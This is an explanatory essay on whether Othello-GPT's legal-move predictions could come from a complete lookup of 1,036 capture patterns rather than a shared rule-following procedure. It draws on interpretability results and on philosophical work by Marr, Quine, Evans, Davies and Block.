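# Is a complete distributed lookup of capture patterns different from implementing the capture rule?

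## What is the capture rule, and what would a complete lookup of it contain?

Othello is a two-player board game in which Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Playing well is hard enough that Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, needed a supercomputer to show that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Identifying legal moves is easy and depends almost entirely on one rule, the capture rule.

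Under the capture rule, a move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one of eight directions (along the row, the column and the two diagonals), the neighbouring squares hold an unbroken run of one or more opposing discs followed by a disc of the player's own colour. A player with no legal move passes.

In the sample game that accompanies the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens at C4 and White answers at C3. Suppose Black continues at D3. All seven discs then lie inside a block of nine squares, and it is White's turn:

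| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | White | Black | empty |
| 4 | Black | Black | Black |
| 5 | empty | Black | White |

White can play at E3. To the left of E3 there is a black disc on D3 and then a white one on C3, and below it there is a black disc on E4 and then a white one on E5. Either line alone would make the move legal. C5 is legal for a similar reason, and White has no other move. White can't play at D2 because the three black discs below it are followed by an empty square, D6, and capturing them would require a white disc there.

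### Two uses of one rule

The capture rule determines which moves are legal and which discs change colour after a move. A move is legal if it captures in at least one direction, so a player checking legality can stop after finding one. To know which discs to flip, the player must check all eight directions, because the World Othello Federation requires flipping every outflanked disc, even when leaving some alone would be better strategy. When White plays at E3, the discs on D3 and E4 both turn white. The black disc on D4, diagonally next to E3, stays black because the square beyond it is empty.

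Takizawa lists finding legal moves and flipping discs as separate rules, and defines a legal move as one that flips at least one disc. Othello software also separates them. In Takizawa's *The maximum number of legal moves of Othello in reachable positions*, one function returns all the legal squares on a board at once, and another takes a chosen move and returns the discs to flip. Nearly all the flip functions in Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, use precomputed tables to find the discs to flip, and Edax is still regarded as playing Othello.

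*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello in much the same way, as a board-update process plus a constraint on legal moves. Anyone following a game from a bare list of moves must first use the flips to work out the current board, then use the legality constraint to work out which moves may come next. The dispute about lookups is mostly about the legality constraint.

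### Othello-GPT

The dispute arose over Othello-GPT, a neural network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained to continue Othello games in *Emergent World Representations*. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with about 25 million adjustable numbers. It received only lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of a board. Each of the 60 squares outside the centre counts as a word, a game counts as a sentence, and the task is to predict the next word. The training games were 20 million sequences of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, whether or not it is a good move.

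Othello-GPT is a transformer that processes its input in eight stages, called layers. At every point in the game the network carries 512 numbers, and each layer adds to their values. Part of a layer brings in information from earlier moves. The rest consists of neurons, which each compute a weighted sum of those numbers and output a single value that is high for some inputs and close to zero for others. Researchers call all these values activations. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) count 2,048 neurons in layer 5 in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*.

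Othello-GPT comes very close to the capture rule but does not match it exactly. On games outside the training set, the trained network's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases, against 93.29 per cent before training. A stricter measure is the total probability the network gives to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that this total stays low but climbs during the game, to about 7 per cent at move 58.

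Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network works with anything like a board. A probe is a small classifier trained separately to recover some fact from a network's activations, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, while more flexible probes got 1.7 per cent wrong. The linear probes' failure came from the choice of labels. As Singh and colleagues recount, later work replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and linear probes then passed 99 per cent accuracy from the end of layer 4 onwards. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) also use these relative labels in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

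This readable state of each square (empty, mine or theirs) is the network's board representation, and it affects the network's predictions. When Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe decoded a different colour on one square, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The usual view, which Singh and colleagues share, is therefore that Othello-GPT first updates its board representation and then derives the legal moves from it.

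### Transcripts, boards and patterns

A lookup is a store of precomputed answers. Calling a network a lookup is vague unless we specify what the entries are. Othello has at least three possible sets of entries, and their sizes span about fifty powers of ten.

The crudest lookup would store game transcripts, listing the legal next moves after every possible sequence of moves. Yong and Yong (2019), in *An estimation method for game complexity*, estimated that there are about $6.5 \times 10^{54}$ complete games. They generated random games, multiplied together the number of options at each turn, and averaged the products, which converges on the true count as the number of games grows. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier estimated $10^{58}$ by assuming 58 moves with ten options each. The 20 million training games are a tiny fraction of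 either total.

Li and colleagues also tested directly for memorised transcripts. They trained a network on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on sequences it could not have seen, so memorised transcripts cannot explain its performance.

This does not fully rule out a lookup of whole boards, because different sequences can lead to the same board, and the missing games may pass through boards that also occur in the remaining ones. Li and colleagues make this point in a footnote. After 13 moves, there are 18,429,618,408 possible sequences (Brobecker, 2006, *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply*) but only 3,772,081,046 different boards (Brobecker, 2006, *Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply*), an average of nearly five sequences per board.

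A complete board lookup would cover up to $3^{64}$ boards, or about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$, since each of the 64 squares can be empty, mine or theirs. Many of these boards are unreachable, meaning they cannot arise in a game played by the rules. For example, the centre squares of a reachable board are never empty, and its discs always form one connected group. Allis sampled boards at random, applied several tests of this kind and estimated that roughly $10^{28}$ would pass. This is an upper bound on the number of reachable positions, since a board can pass such tests and still be unreachable, though later authors often repeat it as the number of Othello positions. Takizawa notes that a board set up by hand can offer 34 legal moves, whereas no reachable position offers more than 33.

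The uncertainty hardly matters here. Each training game contributes one board after 13 moves, so 20 million games can include at most about 0.5 per cent of the boards possible at that stage, with more than forty moves left to play. A network that had only stored boards would have no match for the position by the middle of almost any new game.

The entries in the third lookup are capture patterns. Each pattern is one concrete way for a move to be legal, defined by a square, a direction and the number of opposing discs trapped. White's move to E3 in the example fits two patterns, one to the left and one downwards, each with a single trapped disc. An entry fixes only the squares in its pattern, so one that traps a single disc fixes three squares and covers all $3^{61}$ settings of the other 61.

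A network could hold such an entry as a pattern detector, a neuron or group of neurons that is active when one capture pattern, or one of a small set, is on the board. Singh and colleagues found neurons in Othello-GPT that respond when a particular diagonal makes a move legal. A network with detectors for every capture pattern, and no step shared between them, would be a complete lookup. Unlike the other two, it would have an answer for every board.

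### Counting the patterns

The board's geometry determines the number of capture patterns. The squares in one direction from a given square, out to the edge, form a ray. Trapping $n$ discs takes $n$ squares for the discs and one more for the player's own disc at the far end, so on a ray of $L$ squares, $n$ can be anything from 1 to $L-1$. The ray therefore has $L-1$ patterns, or none if $L$ is below 2.

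The rays running right from the eight squares of a row contain 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 squares. They give 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 patterns, and the rays running left give another 21. There are eight rows and eight columns, so the orthogonal total is 16 × 42 = 672.

Diagonals vary in length, and by the same sum, a diagonal of $m$ squares gives $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ patterns each way. Diagonals of fewer than 3 squares have no room for a capture. Among those that slant in one direction, there are two each of lengths 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which give 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 patterns per diagonal, and one of length 8, which gives 21. That makes 91 patterns one way, which doubles for the two ways along each diagonal and doubles again for the two slants, giving 364. The whole list has 672 + 364 = 1,036 patterns.

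Sorting them by the number of trapped discs gives the same total. There are $32(7-n)$ orthogonal patterns that trap $n$ discs and $4(7-n)^2$ diagonal ones:

| Discs trapped | Squares involved | Orthogonal | Diagonal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 192 | 144 | 336 |
| 2 | 4 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 3 | 5 | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 6 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| 5 | 7 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
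| All | | 672 | 364 | 1,036 |

More than half of the patterns trap only one or two discs. The 36 longest each stretch from one edge of the board to the other.

At most 960 of the 1,036 patterns can come up in a game. The other 76 belong to the four centre squares, 19 for each, which are never empty because discs change colour but never leave the board. The 960 are spread fairly evenly, with 18 for each corner, 16 for every other edge square, and 15 or 17 for each square further in.

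The count of 1,036 also depends on describing the board as "mine" and "theirs", which lets both players use the same entries. If the board were described as black and white, each pattern would need a version for each player, and the list would double to 2,072.

Othello-GPT could easily learn a list of this length. One detector for each pattern would take up about half of the neurons in a single layer. Each pattern also recurs on many different boards, so 20 million games very probably contain many examples of every pattern, though they could not contain many examples of every possible board or transcript.

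### What one entry saves

The ray from the corner A1 along the top row is the seven squares from B1 to H1, which have $3^7$ = 2,187 possible settings. If A1 is empty, how many of these settings make a move there legal?

If the move traps one disc, B1 is theirs, C1 is mine, and the other five squares can hold anything, which gives $3^5$ = 243 settings. Trapping two discs fixes one more square and leaves 81. The remaining lengths give 27, 9, 3 and 1, and the sum is 364. (That this is also the number of diagonal patterns is a coincidence.)

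The other 1,823 settings fail in one of two ways. In 1,458 of them, B1 is empty or already mine, so no run begins. In the remaining 365, a run of opposing discs begins but ends at an empty square or, in one case, reaches the edge.

A table of whole rays would need 2,187 rows. Six capture patterns identify the same captures without error, and no two fit the same ray, because a run of opposing discs can end in only one place. A move that is legal in several directions, like White's at E3, fits one pattern in each of them.

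### The rule as an OR of ANDs

Each capture pattern is a conjunction of simple facts. For example, E3 is legal to the left if E3 is empty AND D3 is theirs AND C3 is mine. A move is legal if at least one of its patterns holds, so the condition for legality is an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Singh and colleagues use the same form to describe what individual neurons in Othello-GPT respond to.

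For a square $s$, write $s+kd$ for the square $k$ steps away in direction $d$, and $L_d$ for the length of the ray in that direction. The whole list for $s$ is then

$$\text{legal}(s) = \bigvee_{d}\ \bigvee_{n=1}^{L_d-1} \Big[\text{empty}(s) \wedge \text{theirs}(s+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{theirs}(s+nd) \wedge \text{mine}(s+(n+1)d)\Big]$$

where $\bigvee$ is a long OR and $\wedge$ is AND. Cao and colleagues distinguish three faults in an illegal move: the square is occupied, the move traps nothing, or the move would have been legal only for the other player. Every bracket in the formula guards against all three, the last by way of the labels mine and theirs.

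The formula is also the capture rule. The first OR corresponds to "in at least one of eight directions", the second to "a run of opposing discs", which can be any length, and the ANDs inside the bracket to "unbroken". On a board of fixed size, these phrases cover finitely many cases, so anyone can write out every case. The result is the list of 1,036 patterns, which would be longer for a larger board. The list contains exactly the cases that the rule implies.

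A complete lookup built from exact detectors makes no mistakes on any of the $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ Othello boards, reachable or not. This makes it different from the familiar case of memorised answers, which fail on new questions. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table only up to twelve, for example, fails at thirteen times fourteen. A lookup of transcripts or boards would likewise fail on the first unfamiliar game, and a collection of heuristics, cues that are usually right but can fail, would eventually pass an illegal move or miss a legal one.

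Many people will still feel that a complete lookup differs from a network that follows the rule. The natural candidate for the difference is a shared procedure, in which one component does the same step of the capture rule for many squares, directions or lengths. For instance, a component might move outward from any square for as long as it meets opposing discs, then check what comes next. A complete lookup has no shared component like this. The detector for one trapped disc to the left of E3 and the detector for two both require an opposing disc on D3, and each checks for it separately.

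A complete lookup and the capture rule agree on whether any move is legal. If the list of patterns is the rule, written as an OR of ANDs, then a network consisting of that list would fit both descriptions, "it follows the capture rule" and "it uses a lookup", on every board. Either the two descriptions are equivalent in this case, or they differ in something other than which moves are legal, and anyone who thinks they differ has to say what that is.

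## Can two systems agree on every case and still follow different procedures?

The usual explanation comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) describes three levels at which one can study anything that processes information. One of his examples is a cash register. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and the steps it follows, such as adding digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the wheels or transistors that carry out those steps. Two registers can use different algorithms and still always print the same total.

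At Marr's computational level, the task in Othello is a function that takes a board and the player to move, and returns the legal squares. Two programs could compute this function in different ways. One uses a shared procedure that steps outward from each empty square, and the other looks for each of the 1,036 capture patterns in turn. Their answers match on every board, so they differ only below the computational level.

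Anyone who can read the two programs can tell which one looks up the answer and which one applies the rule. With Othello-GPT, researchers can read only the weights that training has adjusted, and they have to work out which algorithm describes them. Philosophers of language have long argued about a similar problem in human speakers, who produce correct sentences without being able to say how.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

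Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two systems of English grammar that generate exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one system, boys at another learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit all the boys' speech, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides speakers only if it causes their behavior and they know the rule and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it.

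On these definitions, the capture rule and the list of capture patterns both fit any player who makes only legal moves. Neither guides Othello-GPT, which can't state a rule because it outputs only probabilities for moves.

Quine was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers, who recognised something between fitting and guiding. They held that native speakers follow rules they can't state, and that one of two equivalent grammars can be the one speakers really have in mind. Quine asked what evidence could show which one it is. Because the two grammars agree about every string of words, speakers' judgements about which strings are good sentences can't favour either. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Quine argued that asking native speakers for the correct division doesn't help, because we don't yet understand the question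 ourselves.

Quine allowed that speakers' other dispositions, such as accepting some transformations of a sentence and rejecting others, might convince him that one grammar is implicit in their minds. So he did not conclude that the question is empty, but he wanted criteria for answering it first.

Two of Quine's other remarks show why Othello is a good case for studying his question. He granted that nobody learns English one sentence at a time, since there are infinitely many sentences. So what English speakers know can't be a list of sentences, but this argument doesn't rule out a list of capture patterns, which is finite and fairly short. He also pointed out that if every rival to the simplest grammar were hopelessly complicated, linguists could just choose the simplest and forget about what speakers have in mind. The dispute arises only when both rivals are manageable. In Othello, the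 capture rule is much shorter than the list, but a network could plausibly use either.

### A language of one hundred sentences

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans proposed criteria of the kind Quine had asked for. His example in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (Evans, 1981) is a language small enough for a speaker to know as a list. Each of its 100 sentences joins one of ten names to one of ten predicates. If "a" stands for John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

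A theory of meaning for this language starts from basic statements, called axioms, and derives what each sentence means. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog essay on the debate that followed, sets out three theories that assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences:

| Theory | Axioms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| List | One for each sentence | 100 |
| Compositional | One for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how they combine | 21 |
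| Compositional, with combination built into the predicates | One for each name and one for each predicate | 20 |

Could a speaker know one of these theories and not the others? Evans first conceded that nobody knows such axioms in the way they know ordinary facts. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, uses a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food to explain why. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can use the belief in countless ways, such as keeping the food away from the family, or eating a little more each day to build up resistance. The rat only avoids the food. Similarly, a speaker uses an axiom about the name "a" only to understand and produce sentences that contain "a". Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, people who supposedly have it can rarely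 say what they know, and it is largely inaccessible to consciousness.

The concession makes Evans's account easier to apply to a network, because we can ask how Othello-GPT determines which moves are legal without settling whether it has beliefs about discs.

Evans holds that knowing a theory tacitly means having one disposition for each expression that has its own axiom, and that each disposition is a real state of the speaker, with effects. Wright summarises the view as requiring a satisfactory theory to respect the causal structure of the physical states that make up the dispositions. If the list theory is true of a speaker, they understand the 100 sentences through 100 separate states, whereas if a compositional theory is true, a single state for "a" helps them understand all ten sentences that contain "a".

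This leads to different predictions about learning and forgetting. Someone who knows the language compositionally and learns what a new name stands for can immediately understand it with all ten predicates, while someone who knows the language as a list has to learn ten new sentences. A compositional speaker whose state for "a" is damaged loses all ten sentences containing "a", while a list speaker can lose any one sentence and keep the other ninety-nine.

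Evans meets Quine's demand for observable evidence beyond judgements about sentences by looking at how a speaker gains and loses abilities. At any one moment, the two speakers may give the same answer to every question about what a sentence means.

### Evans's language on the Othello board

Evans's example carries over to capture patterns fairly directly:

| Evans's language | Othello |
|---|---|
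| A sentence, such as "Fa" | A capture pattern, such as E3, to the left, one disc trapped |
| 100 sentences | 1,036 capture patterns |
| The name and the predicate | The square, the direction and the number of discs trapped |
| Knowing what one sentence means | Detecting that one pattern makes a move legal |
| The list theory | A complete lookup |
| One state for "a", at work in ten sentences | One component at work in many capture patterns |
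| The axiom for combining names and predicates | The step that applies a direction and a length to a square |
| Forgetting every sentence with "a" | Losing every capture of one kind |

A compositional account in Evans's style would need 79 components: 64 for squares, eight for directions, six for the number of discs trapped and one for combining them. It could need fewer if it used a procedure that keeps stepping outward while it meets opposing discs, because the same step works for any number of discs and would replace the six separate components. Evans's language has no equivalent of this repeated step, because none of its sentences is longer than one name and one predicate.

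The two cases don't match exactly, and the differences affect the evidence. Any of Evans's names can go with any predicate, but only 1,036 of the 3,072 combinations of square, direction and length (64 × 8 × 6) fit on the board. A shared procedure therefore also has to take the edges into account.

Some losses would also go unnoticed. In the sample game, White's move to E3 captures both to the left and downwards. A network that lost the leftward pattern would still classify E3 as legal because of the downward line. To find the loss, a researcher would have to test positions in which the leftward line is the only one that captures.

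A more serious complication is that even a complete lookup has shared parts. Every detector reads the same board representation, and D3 belongs to 106 of the 1,036 patterns: 34 along its row, 30 along its column and 42 along its two diagonals. If the network's representation of D3 were damaged, about a tenth of its patterns would become unreliable at once. About a tenth of Evans's sentences contain "a", so the damage would resemble forgetting a word. But we could conclude only that the detectors share an input, because a network that used a shared procedure to find captures would suffer the same loss.

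Evans's test therefore has to separate the board representation, which both kinds of network would have, from the step that derives the legal moves from the board. Experiments that damage individual detectors can help if they leave that representation intact.

### One component for many captures

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account in papers published in 1987 and 1991, noticed that patterns of loss can mislead even when nothing is wrong with the input. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts his example of a speaker who stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells kept alive by two kinds of nutrient. When a supply fails, a whole line of cells can fail, and the speaker loses all the sentences with one name or one predicate. The speaker appears to have forgotten a word, but never had a separate state for that word. Davies thought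 the pattern misleads because the nutrient supply is insensitive to the information in the cells.

In Othello-GPT, all the detectors for moves at A1 have to raise the same output, the probability of playing at A1. Damage to that output would remove the effect of all 18 capture patterns for the corner at once, even if the model used a complete lookup.

Davies required a closer connection between cause and content, which he called causal systematicity. Inputs and outputs may follow a pattern, such as every sentence containing "a" being about John. A system is causally systematic with respect to that pattern if the same component helps produce the output in every case and responds to what the inputs have in common. The nutrient supply doesn't meet the second condition. Davies argued that the inputs must then share some internal feature for the component to respond to. In Othello, a component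 that detects the next opposing disc on any square would need opposing discs on different squares to send it the same kind of signal.

For Othello, the test is this: is there one component whose working explains all the captures of a kind?

The answer depends on the kind of capture. A network might have one component for all captures to the left, or for all captures that trap a single disc, and still have nothing that handles captures in general. The diagonal neurons that Singh and colleagues found might also pass the test for a very small kind. Captures from one square along one diagonal come in at most six lengths, so a single neuron that responded to all of them would cover up to six patterns. A strict complete lookup fails the test for every kind that contains more than one pattern, but many designs are possible between such a lookup and one procedure for the whole board.

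A network with eight components that step outward, one for each direction, resembles the 20-axiom theory, in which each predicate carries its own copy of the combining principle. A network with a single stepping component that takes the direction as an input resembles the 21-axiom theory. Davies thought that revision could separate such cases. Changing the combining principle takes one revision in the 21-axiom theory and ten in the 20-axiom theory. Likewise, changing how a run ends would take one edit in the network with a single stepping component and eight in the network with eight. In a complete lookup, it would take an edit to every affected entry. These differences suggest retraining networks under altered rules to see how the change spreads.

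*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that revision solves the problem and suggests that a new version of the nutrient story could defeat it. A mechanism could copy any edit from one memory cell to the rest of its row. Revisions would then spread across ten sentences even though the speaker still stored each one separately. The worry is realistic for neural networks, because training adjusts many numbers together and might change a thousand separate detectors in step. How a network changes is therefore good evidence about its structure, but weaker than finding the shared component and watching it work.

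Very different systems can also fail Davies's test for causal systematicity. A lookup table fails because it has a separate entry for every case. A network can fail because its knowledge is spread over thousands of connections, none of which makes the same contribution from one case to the next. If Othello-GPT failed the test, we could conclude that it lacks a shared procedure. To show that it is a complete lookup, we would need further evidence that it has a separate, exact detector for each pattern.

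Wright raised a different objection, that matching a theory to a speaker's causal structure might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the form of words, and not to their meaning. Someone could similarly object that a component in Othello-GPT responds to a certain signal and not to an opposing disc. This matters little for the question about lookups, because whether many captures depend on the same component is a separate question from what its signals mean.

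### Block's machine and its size

The best-known argument that a lookup differs from the system it imitates is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block described a machine for passing the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation. Programmers first write out every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. Each time the judge replies, the machine does the same with the stored conversations that match everything so far.

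Block concluded that this machine would converse as sensibly as a person but have no intelligence of its own, because its programmers did all the thinking. Whether behaviour is intelligent would then depend on how a system produces it. If so, agreement on every case doesn't show what kind of system we have.

Several critics have replied that Block's machine is far too large to take seriously. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argued that a store of all sensible conversations lasting even a few minutes would not fit in the visible universe. If we assume a machine is smaller than that, a long enough conversation is good evidence that it isn't using Block's method. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, noted that Block's table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and suggested that the difference between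 exponential and moderate growth might explain much of our reluctance to call the machine intelligent. Block answered worries about size by saying that his argument needs only a machine that is possible in principle.

In Othello, the replies from size work well against a lookup of transcripts, which is the closest equivalent of Block's machine and would have more entries than the Earth has atoms. They have almost no force against a lookup of capture patterns, which would fit easily in Othello-GPT and doesn't grow exponentially either. Counting patterns in the same way for a board of $n$ by $n$ squares gives

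$$\tfrac{2}{3}(n-1)(n-2)(5n-3),$$

which increases roughly with the cube of $n$. A board of 16 by 16 squares has 10,780 capture patterns, about ten times as many as the ordinary board. The number of ways to fill the squares, meanwhile, goes from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{122}$.

So a complete lookup of capture patterns, unlike most versions of Block's machine, could be built. But Block's verdict that his machine is unintelligent is less convincing when applied to this lookup. His machine seems stupid partly because each entry is an entire conversation, useful only when that exact conversation occurs, whereas a capture pattern applies to an enormous number of boards. Block could also credit the programmers who wrote the entries, but any pattern detectors in Othello-GPT developed during training.

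McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, raised an objection to Block that doesn't depend on the table's size. Automatic transformations might optimise an ordinary program by turning it into a giant table step by step. McDermott argued that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program. The objection also applies to Othello, since a programmer can derive the list of capture patterns from the capture rule.

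Block's machine also appears briefly in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, as one of the comparisons sceptics use to deny that neural networks understand anything. The paper concludes that Othello-GPT systematically understands Othello, based on Li and colleagues' evidence that the network represents the board. It does not examine how the network gets from the board to the captures, so its conclusion leaves open whether the network uses a shared procedure or a lookup.

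The paper's general definitions don't settle the question either. Under them, a system is memorising when its complexity grows with the amount of training data. A complete lookup doesn't grow this way, since it has 1,036 entries after one million games or 20 million. The paper also requires predictions to stay stable when irrelevant features change, and a complete lookup meets this requirement because squares outside a pattern don't affect that pattern's detector. The lookup would do badly on the paper's further ideal of unified understanding, in which evidence for one part of a model supports the other parts. Confirming that the detector for one trapped disc to the left of E3 is correct is no evidence that the detector for two is correct. But the paper allows for real understanding that falls short of this ideal, and argues that deep learning systems commonly have understanding of that kind.

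Another example in the paper shows why Othello is harder to judge. A network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, training on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a long stretch of training it mostly fails on the other 40 per cent, as it would if it had only stored the pairs it trained on. Later its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises sharply to almost perfect. Testing on unseen pairs can detect memorisation here because the stored pairs are an incomplete lookup. A complete lookup of capture patterns would also give the right answers in new Othello games, so testing on new games can't distinguish it from the capture rule.

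### If no board could tell them apart

According to the deflationary view, if a complete lookup and a shared procedure give the same answer on every possible board, they differ only in how we choose to describe an Othello player. Quine's doubts about equivalent grammars lend some support to this view. The case for it is stronger in Othello than in English, because the list of capture patterns is just the capture rule written out in full.

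Defenders of the view can also point out that much of Evans's evidence concerns learning and forgetting, and that a trained network does neither unless someone intervenes, because its weights stay fixed while it predicts moves. Whether the network has one stepping component or a thousand detectors makes no difference to a person who only wants to know which moves are legal.

Two systems that give the same answers can still differ in more than how we describe them. Suppose two price lists on a computer show identical prices for a thousand products. In one, every row refers to a single cell for the rate of sales tax. In the other, someone has typed the rate into every row. As long as the rate stays the same, customers can't tell the files apart. But changing it would take one edit in the first file and a thousand in the second, and this is a fact about the files before anyone makes the change.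 Evans and Davies claim that speakers can differ in a similar way.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* defends a more modest form of deflation. It accepts that evidence from learning, loss and revision can favour one theory of a speaker over another, but denies that the speaker therefore knows the theory, since a person can speak perfectly well without any grasp of its axioms. For Othello-GPT, this would mean that whether captures share a component is a factual question about the network, but "follows the rule" may be a misleading way to describe the answer. This position seems reasonable, since it gives up only the idea that a shared procedure would amount to knowing the capture rule.

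A harder problem for Davies's test is what counts as one component. Suppose a researcher counts all 1,036 detectors in a complete lookup as one component. Its working explains every capture on the board, so the lookup passes the test it was supposed to fail. Philosophers who argue that any physical system implements any computation rely on a similar freedom in how they describe a system. Davies's test therefore needs a restriction on what counts as one component, such as requiring that the same part carry out the same step each time. Without one, the deflationary view returns, because whether a network has a shared procedure would depend on where the researcher drew the boundaries.

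## Does every implementation of a rule end in a list of checks?

If implementing a rule requires the same part to carry out the same step each time, a program with a loop easily qualifies, because it can reuse one instruction for every square. Othello-GPT has no loops, and information passes through its eight layers only once per prediction. Some commentators have therefore objected that it is unfair to look for a shared procedure in networks of this kind. They argue that an algorithm in a parallel system always looks like a mass of unrelated local checks, because all its steps happen at once.

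### Unrolling a scan

We can test the objection on a small program that decides whether a move to an empty square captures in one direction:

1. Go to the next square in that direction. If there is none, the move doesn't capture.
2. If the square holds an opposing disc, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, the move captures if the square holds the player's own disc and the program has already passed at least one opposing disc.

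Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often speed up a loop like this by unrolling it, which means replacing it with one copy of its contents for each pass. For a move to A1 along the top row, the unrolled program checks whether B1 is theirs, then whether C1 is mine, and if not, whether C1 is theirs, and so on to H1. It contains twelve checks, six for whether a square is theirs (B1 to G1) and six for whether a square is mine (C1 to H1).

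The complete lookup has six detectors for the same ray. The detector for $n$ trapped discs asks about $n+1$ squares, so together they contain 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 27 questions. Over the whole board, the unrolled scan contains 2,072 questions, two for each capture pattern, and the complete lookup contains 3,612. (Both figures leave out the question of whether the move's own square is empty.)

The scan needs fewer questions because it keeps its intermediate results. Write $r_n$ for the fact that the first $n$ squares in direction $d$ from square $s$ are all theirs. The unrolled program works out

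$$r_n = r_{n-1} \wedge \text{theirs}(s+nd), \qquad \text{capture}_n = r_n \wedge \text{mine}(s+(n+1)d),$$

starting from $r_1 = \text{theirs}(s+d)$. If we replace each $r$ with its definition until none is left, the capture of three discs becomes

$$\text{theirs}(s+d) \wedge \text{theirs}(s+2d) \wedge \text{theirs}(s+3d) \wedge \text{mine}(s+4d),$$

which is the corresponding entry in the complete lookup. Doing the same for every square, direction and length produces the whole list.

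Turning the program into the lookup therefore takes both unrolling, which copies the step, and flattening, which removes the intermediate results. After unrolling alone, the program looks like a list of checks, but it still has parts that serve several capture patterns. If we damage $r_1$ for A1 along the top row, all six captures on that ray fail, even though the board representation is intact. After flattening, no part is shared in this way. The objection is right that a parallel version of a program will contain no visible loop, but that version can still have shared parts, which researchers can look for.

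A more efficient program also reuses results across squares. Say that the line beyond B1 closes if, going right from B1, one of the player's own discs comes before any empty square or the edge. A move to A1 then captures along the row if B1 holds an opponent's disc and the line beyond B1 closes. That line closes if C1 holds the player's disc, or if C1 holds an opponent's disc and the line beyond C1 closes. The same result for the line beyond C1 also helps determine whether a move to B1 captures. For the whole board, 336 such results are enough, one for each square and direction with room for a capture.

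### What eight layers allow

Sharing intermediate results takes sequential steps, because each result depends on the one before it. Othello-GPT's board representation is highly accurate by the end of layer 4. Its layers are numbered 0 to 7, so only three remain, and a scan that advanced one square per layer would not reach the end of a long ray.

A faster method combines neighbouring squares into pairs, pairs into fours, and fours into eights, so three rounds cover the seven squares of the longest ray. A depth of three layers therefore doesn't rule out shared results, although it does rule out the most obvious way of producing them.

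But a network doesn't have to scan the line one square at a time. To detect a capture of three discs, a neuron can give equal weight to five facts (one square is empty, three are theirs, one is mine) and become active only when all five hold. If the board representation is clean enough, a single layer of such neurons can cover every pattern. Checking all the squares at once suits a network with few layers and thousands of neurons in each.

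Other commentators have doubted that a transformer of this shape could do anything "more algorithmic". Their main argument is that Othello-GPT can't feed its finished board back into earlier layers. When the network processes move 21, each layer can read only what the layers before it computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete only at the end of layer 4, the first layer that can use it is layer 5, but the board after move 21 should also be complete by the end of layer 4. So Othello-GPT can't have one component that takes the previous board, flips the captured discs and passes on the new board. That method would take up to 60 updates in sequence, but the network has only eight layers.

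This is a strong argument about how the network tracks the board. It is much weaker against a shared procedure for finding legal moves, which starts from the current board and doesn't need the network's results for any earlier one.

The same commentators raised a doubt about the amount of computation that does apply to legal moves. Even if the network had a general check for "two opposing discs to the left, then one of mine", it would have to apply that check at every square within a single prediction. Sharing a check means the network stores fewer different checks, but it may still have to carry out just as many. Each of Othello-GPT's neurons has its own weights for reading the 512 numbers that hold the board, so using the same check at another square would normally take another neuron.

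Some architectures make this kind of reuse easy. A convolutional network, the classic design for recognising images, applies one small detector at every place in a picture. A transformer given a picture of the board, with one position per square, would also apply the same neurons at all 64 squares. Commentators have asked whether such a network would learn a general procedure, and one guessed that it would.

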